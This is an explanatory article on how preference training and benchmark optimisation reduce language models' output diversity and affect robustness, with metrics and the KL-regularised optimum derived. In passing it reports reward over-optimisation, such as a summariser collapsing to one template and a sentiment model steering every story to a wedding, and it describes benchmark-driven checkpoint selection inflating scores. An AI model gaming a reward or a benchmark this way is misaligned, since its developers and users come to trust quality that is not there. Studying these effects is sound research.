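# How benchmark optimisation and preference training affect the output diversity and robustness of language models

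## The training methods and the two properties in question

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. They then train it to follow instructions, to produce responses that people prefer, and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Throughout training, they track its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Users and researchers complain that the resulting models repeat themselves, for example by telling the same few jokes. They also complain that benchmark scores mislead, because a model may solve a test question and then fail when somebody words it differently. Either complaint could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

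### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training assistants. (Nathan Lambert worked on Tülu and Olmo, two families of openly documented models.) Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

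p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over every possible response, and each reply is one sample from it. If a single response has nearly all the probability, repeated samples will look alike. Whoever runs the model can make sampling more or less varied with a setting called temperature. At 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. At 0, it always takes the most likely token, and above 1 it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Training, by contrast, changes the model's own probabilities.

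### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more by Lambert's estimate. The model learns to predict the next token. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the training text and the model's output, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. The objective therefore favours a model whose outputs vary as much as the text does. If people answer a question in five ways in the training text, a perfect predictor would produce each answer as often as it appears there.

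The result is a base model, which OpenAI's listing for *davinci-002* describes as "not trained with instruction following". In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answers with Bush and his dates in office, then stops. Recent base models reflect the web less directly than earlier ones, though. The training described in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, includes a "midtraining" stage that continues text prediction on a more selective mix of data before any assistant training begins.

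Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the loss includes only the tokens of the example response. SFT datasets have grown much larger. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, used about 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

Preference training works from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes for InstructGPT, the developer first does SFT on human demonstrations and then trains a second network, the reward model, on the comparisons. The reward model gives each response a number r(x, y). Its training assumes that the preferred response y₁ beats the rejected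 response y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the SFT model. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Lambert calls this penalty the main defence against over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. AI feedback can replace human feedback throughout this process, and according to Lambert it has already replaced much of it.

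Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

which widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, measured against the reference model. DPO is cheaper and simpler than RLHF, and Lambert credits it with 80% or more of the final performance.

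Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the model's output, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later training of the small model OLMo 2 1B, gives typical settings. The reward was ten times the checker's score, and the KL penalty had a strength of 0.01. The model produced a group of answers for each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the rest. RLVR avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but Lambert lists generalisation to other tasks, which is a robustness concern, as its main difficulty.

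Many developers no longer run these stages just once in sequence. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern that began with MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026 and spread to DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The developer trains several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then trains one general model to match the relevant specialist, token by token, on text that the general model itself produces. The practice is not universal (the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 does not mention it). Where developers do use it, it is much harder to attribute a behaviour of the finished model to one stage.

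### Four routes to a higher score

Benchmark optimisation means choosing data, training methods or model versions because they raise scores on known tests. Developers can do this in four ways, most of which look like ordinary engineering.

Developers can train on data that resembles the tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of SFT data for Olmo 3, which includes 149,958 items labelled "Persona MATH" and 49,980 labelled "Persona GSM". Together they make up a little under a tenth of the 2.1 million SFT examples. MATH and GSM8K are well-known mathematics benchmarks. New problems in the style of a test tilt the model towards one kind of question, but they are not contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. In 2022, OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of FLAN and T0, two models whose training data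 came mostly from academic language tasks. OpenAI concluded that such tasks do not fully represent what customers ask for.

Developers can also reward a model directly for solving tasks that resemble benchmark questions. The RLVR data for OLMo 2 1B is labelled GSM, MATH and "IF" (instruction following), and a further round of training used only the MATH portion.

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to keep. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Olmo team compared the average scores of DPO checkpoints trained at different learning rates. Lambert and Timbers report that Meta ran six rounds of training for Llama 3, using the best models from each round to seed the next. This kind of selection can inflate a score even without test-like training data, because when a developer picks the highest-scoring of twenty checkpoints, part of its lead is luck on that particular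 test. The usual precaution, which the Tülu 3 recipe includes, is to hold some tests back until the end.

The remaining method is to leave the model's weights unchanged and improve the prompt or the harness, which is the surrounding software that provides instructions for using tools. When OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, it also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that put it into an "instruction-following mode", and labellers still preferred InstructGPT. Without that test, some of the improvement that a better prompt could produce might have been attributed to training.

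### Diversity and robustness

Suppose someone asks a model for a joke ten times, then asks it what 17 + 25 is, wording the question ten different ways. One model might tell the same joke every time and always answer 42, so it is robust on that sum but has no diversity in its jokes. Another might tell ten different jokes but answer 42 to only six of the wordings, in which case its jokes are diverse but it is not robust on the sum.

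Output diversity is how much a model's responses differ. The ten jokes concern per-input diversity, which is variation among responses to a single prompt. Cross-input diversity is variation between responses to different prompts, and it is low if poems on unrelated subjects all come out as cheerful rhyming quatrains. Variety is useful for some requests but not for others, such as 17 + 25, which has one correct answer. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists some of the uses that need variety, including creative writing, simulating a varied population for social research, and sampling many attempts at a hard problem in the hope that one is right. The commentary also gives a plausible explanation of why developers tolerate the loss of diversity. Each response often looks better on its own than before, and the sameness is noticeable only to someone who reads many of them.

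Robustness is how well performance holds when the wording, the test items or the domain changes. It concerns correctness and is nearly always desirable. A rewording that changes the meaning should also change the answer, so a fair test has to keep the meaning fixed or work out the new correct answer.

### The 2022 post and its correction

Much of the discussion of diversity goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a researcher writing as janus published in November 2022 while at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that can get stuck producing a few kinds of output. For language models, it means a large loss of output diversity during training, also called diversity collapse.

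janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. At temperature 1 the question "are bugs real?" drew nearly the same reply from text-davinci-002 each time, to the effect that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens had a probability above 99%. The replies from davinci scattered. On a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the probabilities from text-davinci-002 were those of a loaded one.

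The training seems to have done more than lower the effective sampling temperature. When janus raised the temperature to 1.4, little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock answer. However, the same model produced fairly even random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, so the collapse depended on the prompt.

janus also edited the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue. Most of the time the text drifted back to the same ending, which left the existence of bugs up to the individual. That is stability under a changed prompt, but it is hardly robustness. Bugs are real.

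The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with "due to RLHF". Eleven days after publication, janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had disclosed in January, in a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected to the premise that OpenAI had used RLHF. OpenAI then named the method, FeedME, and described it as SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

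The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause either. When a commenter asked Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, which models had written those top-rated outputs, he answered "A mix of previously trained models". If some of them had been through RLHF, SFT may have copied a habit that RLHF created. OpenAI had also used human ratings to select the examples, so preferences shaped the data even without reinforcement learning. The post does include two cases of real RLHF. In one, a summariser that OpenAI had over-optimised against its reward model wrote everything to a single template, including typos. In the other, an anecdote from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, a model trained to produce positive sentiment wrote stories that all ended up at a wedding party. Both models were over-optimised, so these cases are weak evidence about RLHF at ordinary strength.

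A second flaw in the comparison is that text-davinci-002 was probably derived from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, as janus acknowledged in a footnote to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. This matters less for the random numbers, because janus found that code-davinci-002 usually gave much the same spread as davinci.

In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 did not appear. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model close to its reference, while ordinary SFT usually has no such constraint.

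One commenter was unconvinced because they had found text-davinci-003's poems far more monotonous than text-davinci-002's. The post had measured the spread of probability over the next token, which the commenter pointed out can miss sameness in whole texts. For example, a model could have many likely options for each word and still end every story with a wedding. The post's author had tried to compare whole completions using numerical representations of their meaning, but gave up because the method placed similar completions far apart.

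## How diversity and robustness are measured

To detect sameness in whole texts, researchers sample complete responses and compare them with one another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, took 500 prompts, sampled 16 responses to each at temperature 1, and computed diversity in two ways. If D is any score for how varied a set of texts is, then

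per-input diversity = average over the 500 prompts of D(the 16 responses to that prompt)

cross-input diversity = D(one response to each of the 500 prompts)

A per-input score near zero means that the model keeps giving much the same response to the same input. Cross-input scores have no such reference point, because summaries of 500 different posts should differ. They are informative only when compared with another model's scores on the same prompts.

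### Scoring a set of responses

The simplest scores count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a set of responses that keeps reusing the same n-grams is repetitive in its wording. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total number would penalise long responses, since any long text has to reuse words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides instead by the number of distinct n-grams that random drawing would produce. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula for U distinct n-grams among T in total, with a vocabulary of V tokens:

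EADₙ = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) )

The final score is the average for n from 1 to 5.

Two jokes can make the same point without sharing any words. To compare meanings, researchers pass each response through an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a similarity score, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Mean embedding distance is then

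D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses

where eᵢ is the vector for response i. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 for a base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model trained from it, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Embeddings can also place two opposed statements close together, since "bugs are real" and "bugs are not real" are about the same subject. Natural language inference (NLI) models address this by estimating the probability that one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of two responses is P(entailment) − P(contradiction), averaged over both orders, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity across pairs. A score near 0 means the responses entail one another, 1 means they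 are logically independent, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

NLI models are trained on single sentences, so applying them to longer responses requires a workaround. Kirk and colleagues compare sentences sampled from the responses. Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, so two responses that make the same points in a different order could look different. Contradiction between responses is also not always a good sign. On contested questions, one model tested by Karouzos and colleagues scored above 1, and they could not tell whether its responses reflected a range of views or were incoherent.

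The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng published in 2023, converts similarities into an effective number of different responses. For K responses, put the pairwise similarities into a K × K table (with 1s on the diagonal) and divide every entry by K. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λ_K, are K numbers that add up to 1 and show how far the responses spread over independent directions. The score is

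Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

where a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum. If all K responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/K and the score is K.

If every pair among 16 responses has a similarity of 0.88, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 15 × 0.88)/16 = 0.8875, and the other fifteen are each (1 − 0.88)/16 = 0.0075. The entropy of these eigenvalues is 0.656, so the score is exp(0.656), or about 1.9. If every pair has a similarity of 0.68 instead, the largest eigenvalue is 0.7, the other fifteen are each 0.02, the entropy is 1.423, and the score is about 4.2. So when mean distance rises from 0.12 to 0.32, the effective number of responses rises from about two to about four.

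Those distances are realistic. Karouzos and colleagues measured average distances of 0.32 for their base model and 0.12 for the reasoning model, but the Vendi scores were lower, at about 3.4 and 1.8. Real responses cluster, and for a given mean similarity the Vendi score is highest when all pairs are equally similar. Suppose a model tells two jokes eight times each, and the two jokes have a similarity of 0.4. Of the 120 pairs, 64 combine different jokes, so the mean distance is 64/120 × 0.6 = 0.32, the same as before. But the eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.3 and fourteen zeros, which gives a Vendi score of 1.8. By mean distance alone, this model would score the same as one that told sixteen somewhat different jokes.

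Vendi scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of responses. A hundred responses with a uniform similarity of 0.68 would score about 8, and a smaller set with the same similarity would score lower. The score is usually computed from the same embeddings as mean distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

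Comparing programs requires other tools, because ordinary English embeddings handle code poorly and NLI does not apply to it. One method splits each program's syntax tree into pieces, such as a loop, an assignment or a function call, and measures the share of pieces that two programs do not have in common. Another method runs the programs and compares their outputs.

### Length, temperature and wrong answers

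The length correction in EAD assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, whereas a few common words make up much of real text. The correction also has almost no effect on small sets. Answers to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, average 137 words in Karouzos and colleagues' data, so sixteen of them contain about 2,200 words. Drawing that many words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce about 2,140 distinct ones, so EAD divides by 2,140 instead of 2,200, which barely changes the score.

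Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, because two tasks with answers of about 140 words had very different mean embedding distances, 0.128 for GSM8K and 0.262 for TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions). But this comparison is between tasks, averaged over all 13 models. Within a single task, a stage of training could still change both answer length and embedding distance.

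Sampling temperature also affects diversity, so models should be compared at the same settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from every model at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. On the base model, they found that the lower setting reduced EAD by 18% on average, mean embedding distance by 11% and the NLI score by 3%. They had also relaxed a second setting, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. This adds variety, so the effect of temperature alone may be larger. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so their absolute figures are not directly comparable with these.

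Wrong answers distort diversity scores more seriously, because random text is about as diverse as text can be. A model that answers 17 + 25 with assorted wrong numbers scores higher than one that always answers 42. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute mean embedding distance twice, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their base model scored 0.411 over all responses and 0.123 over the correct ones, so much of its apparent variety seems to have come from programs that did not work. The filtered score has a selection bias, however, because it requires at least two correct responses to a problem. A weak model's score therefore comes mostly from problems that are easy for it, while a strong model's score covers nearly all the problems.

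Instead of discarding bad responses, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build quality into the score. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which describes an input format and leaves the model free to decide what the program does. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on every test input, however different the code looks. "Effective semantic diversity" is, in its simplest form,

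number of different valid programs / number of programs generated

Preference-trained models often scored lower than base and SFT models on ordinary diversity measures, but they scored higher once invalid programs no longer counted.

The simple ratio is hard to compare across different numbers of samples. A model that can produce only four distinct programs could score 4/4 on four samples, but at most 4/16 on sixteen. Shypula and colleagues therefore also use a pairwise version, which averages a distance of 0 or 1 over all pairs. The distance is 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise, including when only one is valid. A model that writes the same working program eight times and crashes eight times would score 64/120, or 0.53, while a model that writes the working program all sixteen times would score 0. Their version for stories avoids this problem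 by multiplying the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of both, but it depends on an AI judge for all three numbers.

### Agreement with human readers

Papers usually cite Tevet and Berant (2021) on how well these metrics match human judgement, but they do so for opposite purposes. Kirk and colleagues chose their metrics because Tevet and Berant had shown that they align well with human ratings, while Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper to say that automatic metrics lag behind human judgement. Shypula and colleagues' account of the paper suggests that both could be right, since a metric can correlate with human ratings and still be a poor substitute for them. They report that Tevet and Berant tested whether embedding-based metrics detect the variation produced by sampling temperature and the diversity in human-written text. The metrics did worse than human judges on the human-written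 text.

Newer work has raised more doubts than it has settled. Embedding models learn mostly from human writing, and Shypula and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether scores based on these models capture meaningful diversity in text from language models. They also found little research on using AI to judge diversity, which is one reason they preferred to measure it by running programs. Researchers who count distinct answers must also decide how similar two answers can be before they count as one, and they disagree about the threshold.

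Karouzos and colleagues distinguish the spread of a model's responses from the range of perspectives in them. A model could vary its arguments widely while always reaching the same political conclusion, and none of these scores would show which views had disappeared. Given these limitations, a large fall on several kinds of score is decent evidence of lost diversity, but a small difference on one score is weak evidence.

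### Pass@k

Where a program can check answers, variety has a practical use, because a second attempt may succeed after the first has failed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample k answers and look, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

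pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. With 16 samples, 4 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 792/4,368, so pass@5 is about 82%. Plugging the success rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ would give 76%, which is too low on average because of how the formula bends. When k equals n, the estimator simply records whether any answer was correct.

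Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first model scores close to 100% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k also rises with accuracy and rewards guessing, so it is not a pure measure of diversity. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 99%. Studies often also report majority voting, which scores only the most common of the sampled answers, so a single lucky guess does not count as a success.

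### Three gaps in accuracy

Robustness measures compare a model's performance under two conditions. The most direct one is the drop under meaning-preserving changes:

drop = accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the reworded questions

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat a change to a question as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They checked the riskiest changes, such as typos and split words, with an AI judge, which found 5 failures in 2,400 altered questions, such as breaking up a phrase like "greater than". Human annotators and the judge agreed 94% of the time. The definition doesn't account for how easy a question is to read, and a question full of typos is harder for people too. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by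 standardising its language.

Measured robustness also depends on how the results are summarised. *Brittlebench* groups its changes by type and reports the drop for the worst change in each group, which tends to be larger in bigger groups. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst of six word-level changes caused a drop of 6.5 percentage points, while the average across the six was 3.2.

The second measure is a model's accuracy on a published benchmark minus its accuracy on new questions written to the same specification. A model that has memorised the published questions, or that its developer selected for a high score on them, should do worse on the new ones. Any model should also do worse if the new questions are harder, so researchers need to check difficulty, for example by comparing human scores on both sets or by testing models that could not have trained on the old one. They also need enough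 questions, because with 200 in each set and a true accuracy of 80% on both, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, and a difference of 5 points could easily be chance.

The third is the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar domains, which Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. They measured performance as the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, and calculated the gap by subtracting the news figure from the Reddit figure. A small gap can be misleading because a model that does badly in both domains also has a small gap, so they also report absolute performance and head-to-head comparisons between models.

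The reference summaries may also be easier to beat in one domain than in the other. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the base model beat the reference for 48% of the articles in CNN/DailyMail, the news collection that Kirk and colleagues used, but for only 27% in XSum, another news collection, and 26% of Reddit posts. The reference summaries may therefore matter as much as the domain, so the difference between two models' gaps is safer evidence than the size of either gap.

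### Splitting the variance in correctness

Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers are unstable. If a rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, for example, accuracy does not change. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of correctness into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts.

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under wording j, and 0 if not. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which it gets item i right, and p the average of pᵢ over all items. The distance of any single result from the overall average has two pieces:

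Yᵢⱼ − p = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

Now square both sides and average over all items and wordings. The cross term vanishes, because for each item the differences Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ add up to zero. Since Y is always 0 or 1, its variance within an item is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the total variance is p(1 − p). This leaves

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the item part, which is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. The second is the prompt part, which is large when the model's answer to the same item switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. The brittleness share is the prompt part divided by the total. To get a single figure for a model, Romanou and colleagues add up the prompt parts over all benchmarks and divide by the sum of the totals.

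The share is easy to misread, because its denominator depends on accuracy. Consider two models on a test of 100 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 98 | 50 |
| Items always wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Items right half the time | 2 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 55% |
| Item part | 0.0049 | 0.2225 |
| Prompt part | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.2475 |
| Brittleness share | about 50% | about 10% |

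Model B has five times as many unstable items as model A, yet its brittleness share is a fifth of model A's. Model A is right so often that it has almost no variance, and its two unstable items account for half of what remains. Romanou and colleagues similarly read a high share on a benchmark as a possible sign that models have little room left to improve on the test. A high share for a single model calls for the same caution. The variance due to prompt wording is a better guide than its share of the total. Doubling this variance gives the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question produce one right answer and one wrong one, which is 1% for model A and 5% for model B.

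The prompt part can also include variation that has nothing to do with wording. If software samples answers at random, a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next with the prompt unchanged. The full decomposition has a third term for this:

total variance = item part + prompt part + average variance between repeated runs

Estimating the third term requires running each prompt wording several times. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they describe their estimate of the prompt part as an upper bound.

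If a model is sampled only once per wording of a question, a loss of diversity can look like a gain in robustness. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. The variance in correctness that appears to come from wording would be about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, even though wording has no effect. This figure would fall to zero if further training made the model give the correct answer every time, or the same wrong answer every time.

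## What the training objective predicts

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution, so researchers can use the rewards and the reference model's probabilities to calculate a perfectly trained model's output distribution and check how varied it is, without training anything. Several groups have done this since 2024 and found that, at the penalty strengths developers usually choose, the solution is far less varied than the preferences of the people who rated the responses. They disagree about which part of the procedure causes this.

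### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. With the KL penalty written out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response. Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

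Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, which is also the optimum for DPO. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this derivation that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, so we should study the shape of that target.

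Z also cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

The reward gap is divided by β and then exponentiated, so when β is small, even a small gap greatly changes the odds. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 when β is 1, by 2.7 when β is 0.1, by about 22,000 when β is 0.01, and by about 10⁴³ when β is 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The RLVR settings for OLMo 2 1B, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and a β of 0.01, imply a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ in favour of a correct answer over an equally likely wrong one. The developer wants this amplification when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, but it is a problem when both responses are good and the reward model happens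 to score one slightly higher.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that an exponential is never zero, so every response that the reference model might produce keeps some probability. The proof is sound, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, and a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never turn up in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues instead ask whether all the high-reward responses have a high probability, which is closer to what users complain about.

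### From a majority to near-unanimity

How large are the reward gaps likely to be? Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work them out from the raters' disagreements. A reward model that fits the data perfectly makes σ of the reward gap equal to p, the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂, so the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The ratio then becomes

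π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model produces the two equally often, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 60/40 = 1.5. Raised to the tenth power, they become 57.7, so the trained model gives answer A 57.7/58.7 of the time, or about 98%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. The same calculation for other splits gives these probabilities for answer A:

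| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When there are more than two answers and raters' choices fit the same kind of model, the share of raters who would pick each answer first replaces p. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If a model were equally likely to give each answer before training, then training it to the optimum with a β of 0.1 would make it recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

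The same effect can hurt problem-solving. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. Sixteen attempts in those proportions would almost certainly include at least one that uses coordinates. If training has shifted the split to 98% classical and 2% coordinates, the chance of getting at least one falls to about 28%.

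Slocum and colleagues also suggest that a trained model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if the rater has no strong preference between them. This depends heavily on β. If the reference model uses both words equally and the rater prefers one by 52% to 48%, the trained model would choose that word 69% of the time at a β of 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.01. An exact tie would leave the reference model's proportions unchanged.

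The reference model's probabilities can also outweigh the raters' preferences. In the 60/40 example, answer B would keep an equal share only if the reference model had made it 58 times as likely as answer A. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off in a small simulation with two good responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the other had a reward of 1 but a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely when β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. The trained models did switch from the first response to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. So β largely determines whether the model gives the response that was likelier under the reference model or the one with the higher reward, and both are common only near the crossover.

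Amplifying the majority's preference is useful when the minority made mistakes, because it corrects those mistakes much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. But a record of which response a rater picked does not show whether the dissenters made a mistake or had different tastes.

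Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this amplification, because it does two jobs with one setting. It can be split as

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy(π, π_ref) − entropy(π)

The entropy term favours variety, and the cross-entropy term favours text that the reference model finds likely. Since β controls both, raising it to get more variety also ties the model more closely to the reference. The proposed remedy is to give each term its own setting. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) also blame the penalty, because it passes on the reference model's biases even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

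Removing the KL penalty, however, would reduce diversity further. Xiao and colleagues show that if 51% of raters prefer one response and there is no penalty, the optimal model produces that response every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to reward maximisation itself, not to the KL penalty. The penalty is the only part of the objective that preserves diversity, and at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve much. The formula is compatible with both accounts, which differ mainly in whether they compare RLHF with a model that reproduces the raters' proportions or with one trained on reward alone.

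### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the "reverse" direction, which averages over the trained model's responses. It is large when the trained model produces text that is unlikely under the reference model, but small when the trained model stops producing text that is likely under the reference model. The "forward" direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it is large when the trained model stops producing them. Textbooks call the reverse direction mode-seeking and the forward direction mass-covering, which suggests that switching to forward KL could protect diversity. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues proposed a version of DPO in 2023 that works with a family of divergences, including forward KL.

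GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook labels are misleading here. They come from problems in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A language model is flexible enough to have many peaks, and could match the target by minimising either divergence. In reinforcement learning, however, reversing the penalty changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

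π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

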